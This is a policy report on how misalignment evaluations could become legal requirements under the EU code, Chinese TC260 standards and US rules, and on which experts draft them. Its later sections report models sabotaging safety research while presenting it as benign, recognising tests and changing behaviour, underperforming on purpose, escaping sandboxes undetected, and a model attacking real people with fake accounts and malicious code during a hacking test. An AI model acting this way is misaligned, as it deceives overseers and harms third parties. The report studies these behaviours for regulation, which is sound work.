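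If evaluators need no licence, a developer can choose the one that asks the easiest questions, and a duty to have an audit achieves little. Licensing would make that harder, but somebody would have to decide what a competent evaluator knows, and strict conditions could exclude most of the few organisations that do this work today. The court test would be especially hard to meet with evidence from misalignment evaluations. A model that deceives its testers in 3% of trials is cause for concern, but a judge would probably not call the danger imminent.

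### China's standards committee

China's AI safety standards come mainly from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guides its work, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat. Its members include government institutes, universities and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. By 2016 the committee had also admitted a few foreign companies, including Microsoft and Intel.

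The foreword of a Chinese national standard lists the organisations and people who drafted it. CEN and CENELEC disclose less about JTC 21. TC260 also publishes drafts for comment. But the list does not show who asked for which requirement, and TC260 has no counterpart to the independent trade unions and consumer groups that have guaranteed access in Europe.

The code at the start of a standard's number indicates its legal force. "GB" marks a mandatory standard and "GB/T" a recommended one. These were TC260's main texts on generative AI at the end of 2025:

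| Text | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Mandatory since September 2025 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Security of generative AI services, including training data and tests of their answers | Recommended, in force since November 2025 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, version 2.0 | Risks of AI in general and ways to reduce them | Advice, published in September 2025 |

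Companies have reason to follow the standard even though it is only recommended. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. TC260's requirements set out how to do that assessment. A company can in theory ignore them, but it then has to persuade the regulator in some other way that its service is safe.

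The February 2024 document on which the standard builds requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The EU code dropped percentage targets partly because companies could game them. Companies could game these targets too, since each compiles its own question bank.

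Most of the 31 risks concern the model's output, such as content that threatens the state, discriminates or infringes someone's rights. The 2024 document also urges companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it includes no test for any of these.

The AI Safety Governance Framework goes further into catastrophic risk. Its first version, from 2024, warned that AI could spread knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might seek power and compete with humans for control. The national computer emergency response centre led the work on version 2.0, with research institutes and companies. This version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Like NIST's guidance, its recommendations are voluntary. None of the texts in the table requires a dangerous-capability evaluation or a test for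 loss of control.

### The two countries compared

| | California and New York | The White House framework | China's TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail | Each company | Officials, with companies they invite | Government institutes, universities and companies |
| What the public can read | The company's framework and release reports, with redactions | The executive order, but not the framework | The standards and the names of their drafters |
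| What happens to a company that ignores it | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Nothing formally, but possibly export controls | A mandatory standard is law, and ignoring a recommended one can cost it its registration |

Chinese companies help write a common text that the government then applies to all of them, while each American developer decides for itself what California will hold it to. The Chinese method produces firmer requirements because a company cannot lower a pass mark by editing its own policy. But those requirements reflect the government's main worry, which so far has been content. California's law names weapons and loss of control, yet a company with a weak framework can easily comply.

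The secrecy of the technical detail depends less on a country's political system than one might expect. Anyone can look up how many questions a Chinese chatbot must answer acceptably, but the public can't find out how well an American model must perform at hacking before the NSA counts it as a covered frontier model.

A binding test for loss of control would also have to come from a different source in each country. In the United States, a developer could create one at any time by committing to it in its framework, but the test would bind only that developer, and only until it changed the framework. In China, TC260 would have to turn the advice in its framework into a standard, and the regulator would have to ask for the test results before registering a service.

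## How much alignment expertise do the drafting bodies have?

About 600 people worldwide did technical AI safety research full-time in 2025, according to the most detailed public estimate. JTC 21 alone has more than 200 experts, equal to about a third of that field. Only a handful of them write the text, so the committee would need far fewer alignment researchers than it has seats, but nobody outside it knows whether it has any. The other bodies disclose more about their staff, but most of them advise, test or enforce rather than draft.

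### Counting the researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, lists 67 active organisations and estimates their technical staff at 604 full-time equivalents, a unit that counts two half-time workers as one. It estimates that about 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The corresponding figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

The author made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published research. The list also covers more than alignment research, since it includes groups that mainly protect AI systems against attackers.

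The post lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together 15% of its total. These figures are probably too low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had kept revising old figures upwards and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher.

The post lists 50 technical people at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. The institute said in August 2025 that about 90 of its roughly 250 staff were technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Some of the 90 may be software engineers whom the post's author would not have counted, but the gap fits the commenter's suspicion.

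Olson (2026) separately estimated the companies' safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the total at roughly 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, more than ten times the forum post's figure. Much of the difference is probably because "safety" can also cover content moderation and policy work.

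Replacing the post's numbers for these companies with Olson's figure would raise the worldwide total to about 890 and the companies' share to 42%. On these very rough numbers, AI companies employ between a seventh and two-fifths of the field. This matters for drafting because some bodies exclude company employees and others welcome them.

### What JTC 21's secrecy hides

Neither count of JTC 21's members breaks them down by speciality. Without a list of names, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has no alignment researchers or several who don't publicise their membership. With such a list, anyone could identify any alignment researchers from their publications in an afternoon.

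None of the European Commission's seven observers comes from the AI Office's safety unit, which is a small clue about the committee's alignment expertise. Their absence is understandable, since the committee works on high-risk systems. But it means the officials who know most about misaligned behaviour do not regularly attend the meetings where experts decide what "robustness" or "human oversight" requires.

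The forum post suggests that little of the field works on standards full-time. AI Standards Labs, with two people, is the only non-government organisation in the post's two lists with "standards" in its name.

### The AI Office and its contractors

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Cybersecurity training prepares people well to judge whether a model can attack a network or whether a company protects its model weights, but it is less useful for working out whether a model is deceiving its testers.

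Virkkunen did not say how many of the unit's staff had worked on alignment, but some had relevant experience. Transformer reported that the unit's first member, Jan Brauner, was a researcher at Oxford and RAND, and that Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK institute. The unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, comes from digital policy, where he has two decades of experience, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. His post had been vacant since June 2024.

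The Commission is adding staff to its AI Office. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office would gain 38 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the safety and compliance units at a combined 71 people and expected about 40 more positions during 2027. If these are the same posts, most of the new staff will arrive long after enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

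The office also buys expertise. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* describes a EUR 9.08 million tender with six lots. Five cover particular risks, including weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and the sixth covers software for evaluating AI agents. The contractors for the five risk lots will run workshops and build evaluation tools. They will also do some of the drafting, by writing a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessment.

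A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and Siméon Campos's organisation SaferAI. Over three years they will produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds for the AI Office, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The thresholds would not be binding, but the office could compare them with those a company sets under the code and ask why the company's were higher.

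The lot on loss of control, the closest to misalignment, is worth EUR 1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*. If it runs for three years, it provides EUR 600,000 a year. That would pay about six people at the top of the AI Office's advertised salary range, with nothing left for computing power.

Some of the suppliers serve more than one government. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar evaluations from NIST's AI center in the United States (SecureBio, 2026). The AI Office chose a consultancy for the lot on sociotechnical risks, which concern AI's effects on society, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

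### Sixty scientific advisers

The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent experts. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Unlike JTC 21, the panel has a public membership list, with biographies and declarations of interest. Most members work in academia and serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

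The panel includes three of the nine people who wrote the code's Safety and Security chapter: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung. It also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the panel. The European Commission says the members' fields include capability evaluation, technical ways to reduce risk, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. It does not list alignment separately, so there is no official count of alignment researchers even for this panel.

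The selection rules let the panel draw on experts from outside the EU, whereas the AI Office hires only EU citizens. Eleven members are nationals of countries outside the EU and the European Economic Area, including Canada, the United States and China, though no country can have more than three members. But the rules also limit the panel's expertise by excluding every researcher at an AI company. Members may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during their term, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported. This protects the panel's independence, but it might also deter external evaluators, who often need a contract with a company to test its models.

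The European Commission (2025) asked candidates to declare their own interests and relevant circumstances of close family members. Some overlap between advisers and contractors is hard to avoid because so few specialists are available. FAR.AI, for example, has a co-founder on the panel that advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and also has a contract to develop some of those methods.

The panel can alert the office to systemic risks and advise it on which models to classify as risky, but it cannot write requirements. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That meeting is too recent to judge the panel's influence on the office's decisions.

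### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's safety unit has staff in total. It started with GBP 100 million, while the AI Office had EUR 46.5 million, according to figures cited by Transformer. The institute can pay more than the normal civil service rate and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its hires include Geoffrey Irving, who joined from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI.

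The United Kingdom had no law comparable to the AI Act for which the institute's researchers could write the technical detail. They influence binding rules mainly when bodies elsewhere adopt their methods or hire their colleagues. Two of the code's authors had helped set up the institute, and Grosse-Holz left it for the AI Office. At least two AI Office employees joined the institute in 2025.

The forum post lists NIST's AI center under governance, with ten people. That number is a guess based on public information, and because staff left in 2026, it is weak evidence of the center's current expertise.

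### Why so few researchers take part

For her doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed members of JTC 21 and found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part. A team can have one person attend a meeting while another studies the comments on the draft, whereas a lecturer who joins alone has to do both between classes.

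Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, conducted 50 semi-structured interviews at Oxford. They chose a mix of people who develop standards at traditional bodies, work for rival groups such as business consortia, or use standards in government or industry, because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution writing more of them. The interviewees praised the international bodies' reputation and procedures but identified four problems: participation, low adoption, questions of value, and the speed and complexity of the technology.

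Their case study was fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it represents every subject, so it is indirect evidence about alignment researchers. Marta Ziosi also has first-hand experience of the alternative, because she helped write the code.

Inexperience with standardisation is probably another obstacle, as it is for the organisations with guaranteed access. Someone who can detect deception in a model may not know that a test introduced by "should" is optional, or that a national committee has to support a comment before it counts in a vote. Learning this takes time, and an average European standard takes six years to develop.

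Researchers also get little academic credit for drafting standards. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, though they can keep using their own material if this does not harm the joint text. A researcher who designed a test for agents that evade oversight and offered it to JTC 21 could probably still publish the test, but she could not share the draft that contains it. Roberts and Ziosi note that many standards bodies do not disclose who took part in drafting, so she would also have little to show a hiring committee. Nobody has measured how many researchers this deters. The JTC 21 members whom Gornet interviewed complained about time and money.

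Pay is the main obstacle for permanent jobs in government. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many in it left for the United States or European cities with more AI companies than Brussels. A company that sends an employee to JTC 21 avoids these problems because it keeps paying the employee's salary.

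### Paying for expertise

Public money can remove some of these obstacles. In 2024 the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the AI Office in two hiring rounds. Its grants for standard-setting go to civil society and small firms, so an alignment researcher can benefit only by working with one of them.

The AI Office's tender reached AI safety organisations more directly. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* cited it as an example of the opportunities they were missing. By February 2026, FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI had all won work under it. The contracts pay for researchers' time and let them work as a team without becoming EU officials. It will not be clear whether the contracts lead to better requirements until the AI Office uses the results.

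Temporary government posts may help too. Anderljung was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office before he helped write the code and then joined the scientific panel. His career is only one case, but it suggests that researchers who have worked inside government are easier to appoint later.

### Does the shortage matter?

The code of practice is the best evidence that a shortage of researchers doesn't determine what gets written. Nine people wrote its Safety and Security chapter, several of them from safety research and evaluation, and a field of 600 can spare nine. The work also avoided most of the obstacles that discourage researchers from joining JTC 21, because it took months instead of years and brought public credit.

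The drafters' knowledge affected the code's content. They told companies to consider that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, a problem that a product certification specialist would be unlikely to raise. But their expertise did not make every requirement firm. They tried percentage targets and withdrew them, and they let companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. Because the drafters also worked under a different procedure from JTC 21, nobody can say how much of the code's detail came from their expertise and how much from their freedom to decide.

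Other kinds of knowledge are arguably scarcer than alignment expertise. The AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused the technical specialists in Gornet's study. She argues that standards remain general because the standards bodies avoid difficult value judgments and because one text has to cover systems with very different uses. She proposes writing standards for particular uses. Writing one for recruitment software would take people who understand hiring and discrimination law, and an alignment researcher would have little to add.

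Legal and auditing skills matter for the most capable models too. An experienced legal drafter might have noticed the "and/or" in the final code that lets a company argue that it need not test how its model tends to behave. An auditor would ask what evidence an inspector needs to tell a thorough evaluation from a careless one.

The opposing argument is that generalists write process checks because they cannot specify technical ones. A person who has never tried to draw out a model's hidden abilities can still write that a company "shall document its testing procedure". Few people would object to that requirement, and an inspector can easily check compliance. JTC 21 finished its standard on quality management before the ones on robustness and cybersecurity, which is consistent with this argument. But that order fits Gornet's explanation equally well, and technical standards may also take longer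 to write. Keeping the list of members secret also makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, because outsiders don't know the members' specialities.

On the evidence so far, alignment specialists seem most needed to decide what a test should look for. Turning that decision into a legal duty that companies cannot easily avoid requires legal drafting and political support, which more alignment researchers would not provide.

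Roberts and Ziosi want traditional standards bodies to handle "trailing-edge" issues, on which knowledge is fairly settled, and newer, faster partners to write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. Misalignment evaluations are clearly leading-edge, so on this view joining JTC 21 would be a poor use of alignment researchers' time.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body for AI safety, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They could staff it with some of the best-informed researchers, but those researchers would be writing tests for their own employers. A public body that wanted independent experts with the same knowledge would have to recruit them from the rest of the field.

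The shortage is probably most harmful when somebody has to check a company's work. The forum post lists only three organisations that mainly do evaluation: the UK institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Others, such as FAR.AI, also test models, so the true number is higher, but Lawfare describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own unit. Every evaluator who leaves to draft rules or work for an AI company makes it slightly easier for a provider to claim the code's exemption for failing to find a qualified one.

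## Can a test for misalignment be written as a legal requirement?

A company that has to withdraw a model because it failed a test will want someone else to repeat the test. If the second assessor reaches a different verdict, the regulator's decision will look arbitrary. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards and the code of practice therefore both call for reproducible tests. According to the text of the code on the Future of Life Institute's website, a company can demonstrate reproducibility by having an independent party repeat an evaluation, or by giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation.

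Dangerous-capability evaluations come fairly close to meeting this condition. Misalignment evaluations are much further from it, because assessors must interpret a model's behaviour and because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

### Two tests from the same institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs both kinds of test. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the challenge.

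The institute's misalignment test checks for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of a research assistant inside a leading AI company. A model might be asked to produce training data that makes another model less inclined to preserve itself. The model being tested can do the work properly, refuse, or sabotage it by quietly doing it badly.

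| | Hacking challenge | Research sabotage test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Retrieve data from a simulated network | Help with AI safety research, with opportunities to spoil it |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, internet access on | A second model plays the user and the computer system, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach |
| Scoring | The model finds the data or it doesn't | A language model grades the transcript, and people review some of what it flags |
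| Threshold | None in the test itself | None in the test itself |
| Main sources of error | Faulty set-up, cheating, too little effort to draw out the model's ability | Grading mistakes, too few scenarios, a model that recognises the test |

Two assessors who use the same network, tools and computing budget should report similar success rates on the hacking challenge. If they disagree, the most likely reason is the set-up. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that no model could solve it. An assessor who saw only the score might have concluded that the model being tested lacked the skill. But the model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own systems. A different fault led to the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains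 that an outside partner had built the tests, and that Claude's instructions ruled out internet access but the connection was live.

Test conditions also change over time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI used to give models internet access because a real attacker would have it. In 9 of the 43 runs of the July challenge, Mythos 5 used that access to act against real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened the controls before resuming them. A lower success rate in October than in June might therefore mean only that the model had fewer tools. Assessors can deal with this by recording the test conditions precisely.

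A model might also hide what it can do. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS of an earlier report by the institute, says that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

The sabotage test requires much more judgement. The grading model flagged a few transcripts as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and found that all were false alarms, mostly because the tested models had given reasonable grounds for imperfect work. The researchers also had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grading model on, so they could not tell how many real cases it would miss.

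Even counting how often the tested model refuses is difficult, because the second model can rewind the conversation. A single run may then contain one branch in which the tested model refuses and another in which it complies. Souly and colleagues report results for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over all branches. Assessors who chose different measures could get different rates from the same transcripts.

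More time and better tools bring the result of a hacking challenge closer to what the model can really do, but more pressure in a sabotage test can create the conduct the testers are looking for. There is therefore no obviously correct amount of pressure for a law to prescribe. The second model originally had instructions to find misalignment, and it sometimes turned harmless tasks into worrying ones. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework for them. When the researchers removed these instructions, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

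The institute has since expanded the test to 297 scenarios. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of four newer Claude models sabotaged the research unprompted. The researchers then gave the models a history in which the sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but presented the work as benign in its output.

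A regulator who used only the first result would pass all four models. One who used the second might fail Mythos Preview, though a model may never be given such a history in real use. The institute says it is unclear how continuing sabotage relates to starting it.

The code does not specify which result should count. A company must define its risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and it "may additionally incorporate" propensities. It must take the results of its misalignment evaluations into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but no tier has to depend on them.

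### Models that recognise the test

A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

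Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. For each transcript from its automated audits, an investigator examined the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the older Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

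Better simulations solve only part of the problem. Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulated environment and asked models to tell the transcripts from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify, because models noticed how sensitive and consequential the tasks were. The researchers argue that this matters less if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. That is plausible for a model that already does safety research inside a company, but it is little reassurance for situations that have not yet occurred outside tests.

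Suppose a model switches off a monitoring script in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing, but never when it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. If *s* is the share of test runs in which it acts on that suspicion, the measured failure rate is (1 − *s*) × 10%.

| Share of runs in which suspicion changes the model's conduct | Measured failure rate | Expected failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
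| 0% | 10% | 30 |
| 43% | 5.7% | 17 |
| 90% | 1% | 3 |
| 96% | 0.4% | About 1 |

In the last row, an assessor has about a 30% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs. Two honest assessors could therefore run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it ever misbehaves.

Assessors could easily correct the result if they knew *s*, the share of runs in which suspicion changes the model's conduct. But they don't, and a measured rate of 0.4% corresponds to a true rate of 10% if *s* is 96%, but only 0.7% if *s* is 43%. The 96% figure is an extreme case, since Mythos 5.2 may have considered that it might be in a test and still behaved as it otherwise would have.

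Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run of the July hacking challenge, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

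Anthropic investigated the same incident separately. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but differed on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or greater awareness of the test. Better training would justify passing the newer models, but if they behaved well because they were more aware of the test, their results are little evidence of how they will behave in use.

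### Who writes the methods?

AI companies write many of the methods that others use to test them. The sabotage test, for example, builds on Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. The test's simulated environment imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The second model, which runs the conversation, is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the four models in the first round were also Anthropic's.

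The institute had practical reasons for these choices. Sonnet 4.5 did best in the institute's early comparisons, and a realistic test has to imitate a realistic product. But a government test that relies on a company's model is hard to repeat exactly once the company withdraws that model. The model may also overlook conduct that it shares with closely related models.

UK AISI also shares its own methods with others. It has released parts of its evaluation software, including a toolkit called Inspect, and has agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on best practices. By the time it published its first trends report, it had studied more than 30 advanced systems.

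Two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, develop methods and run tests. Apollo wants companies to make specific claims that outsiders can check. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six such claims about the systems that watch AI agents inside a company, for instance that monitors cover every internal use. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also publishes work on testing, including third-party evaluations.

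None of these organisations needs a seat on a standards committee for its methods to acquire legal significance.

### How "state of the art" brings the methods into the code

The code applies Article 55's phrase "state of the art" to evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimates, so the drafters did not have to name a method. Suppose Apollo publishes a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. To include the method in a standard, JTC 21 would have to take it through its whole drafting procedure. Under the code, every signatory would have to match the method once it counted as the forefront of the field. Companies that had already released a model might have to update their reports, because a major improvement in evaluation methods can undermine their case that the risk is acceptable.

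This flexibility suits a field in which last year's test may already be obsolete. But no one announces when a method has become state of the art, so a company can argue that a demanding new test is still experimental, and its own researchers may be among the few people able to judge whether that is true.

The glossary gives companies more direct influence through the term "best practice", which it defines as what providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves. The state of the art has to go beyond this, but where the code requires only something "appropriate", best practice can be enough. If all the large developers settled on the same modest safety margin, they could argue that it had become best practice and was therefore appropriate.

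A single number in the code's text can prevent an industry from lowering the standard by habit, as with the time given to outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every company allowed a week, a week would become best practice. But the code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a company that allows five needs a good explanation.

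Companies may also hesitate to publish their best tests. A company that publishes a stricter sabotage test raises the standard for itself as well as its competitors. If it keeps the test private, the AI Office may never learn that a better method exists. The planned standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could help by publishing such methods, or it could build industry consensus around easier ones.

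The AI Office has some ways to resist this. The forefront of research includes work done outside the companies. Signatories must also keep a justification for the method they chose and provide it on request. The Office could compare these justifications and publish guidance on which methods it no longer considers adequate, but it would need enough specialists to win the argument with the companies.

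### Four ways to draft the duty

Suppose the Commission wanted to require a test for research sabotage. It could choose among four kinds of rule, with wording along these lines:

| Kind of rule | Illustrative wording | Who reaches the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test and threshold | Run these 297 scenarios, and do not release a model that sabotages the work in more than 1% of runs | The text, once someone has counted |
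| Duty to follow a process | Run a state-of-the-art test for sabotage and document it | The company |
| Duty to argue that risk is acceptable | Explain why the risk of sabotage is acceptable | The company first, then the regulator |
| Access for external evaluators | Let qualified outsiders test the model for sabotage | The evaluators, if the law gives their findings any effect |

A fixed test gives companies the most certainty and needs the fewest expert officials. China already uses numerical pass marks for chatbots' answers. The nearest equivalent for the EU code's four specified risks is a public index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026). The index scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 existing tests. Anyone can inspect the code, the results and the choice of tests. Two language models did the grading, and they agreed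 with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The index also shows how much a law would have to specify. Emmerson and colleagues excluded answers to the original published questions from the final scores because models may have seen those questions in training. They used reworded questions and simulated work situations, but a human rater judged that only 83% of a sample still tested the same harm. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted each model's worst response to an item instead of its average. If a law set a pass mark without specifying which of these two methods to use, whoever calculated the scores could affect whether a model passed by choosing between them. The researchers do not present the index as a measure of legal compliance.

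Refusals create the same problem. In one of UK AISI's recent tests, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, ifeng reports. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. If the legal limit were 20%, the model would fail if regulators counted only the runs where it tried, but pass if they counted all runs.

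Careful drafting can settle how to count, but it cannot stop a model from recognising a test that has been the same for years. A public test would also become a target for training. The regulator could keep the scenarios secret and replace them often, but then outsiders could not check whether the test was fair. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that mandatory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient if a model can conceal its capabilities. The argument applies at least as strongly to a model that can conceal its tendencies.

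The code mainly requires companies to follow a process, which lets testing adapt more easily to change. If models learn to recognise a scenario, assessors can replace it without waiting for an amendment. But a company can follow every step and still choose easy scenarios.

The process could require more detailed reporting, such as how many runs a company made, how it counted refusals, how it checked the grader, and how often the model acted on a suspicion that it was being tested. Other assessors could then see why their results differed. The code already requires at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but five samples are unlikely to include rare misconduct. If a model fails in 0.4% of runs, there is about a 2% chance that any of the five shows a failure. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should do so routinely for misalignment evaluations.

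The third option lets a company combine evidence that no single test can provide. It might argue that its model rarely sabotages work, that monitors would catch most attempts, and that the model cannot reach anything critical. The code includes a version of this duty and also requires a company to describe foreseeable conditions that would undermine its justification.

Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview is an example of such an argument. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. A pass mark would not have brought out these admissions. But the company judged its own argument, and another expert could accept every fact in it and still consider the risk too high. If a regulator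 punished companies for admitting errors, they would probably admit fewer in later reports.

External evaluators can be given access to a model before anyone agrees on a test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. At the middle level they can see some of its internal workings, and at the highest they have full access and can train it further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match these levels to the code's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but acknowledge that the match may change. The level matters a lot for misalignment, because a model may internally represent a situation as a likely test without writing this in its answers or reasoning. An outsider would need more than the lowest level to repeat Anthropic's study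 of Mythos 5.2's internal states.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious form of access, in which evaluators work inside the company and can reach systems, staff and documents much as an employee can. They could then read the records of a model's everyday work, where there are fewer signs of a test. Two of the paper's co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, helped write the code.

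There have been two trials so far. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and editorial control for the evaluators. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but the companies could abandon that commitment more easily than a statutory duty.

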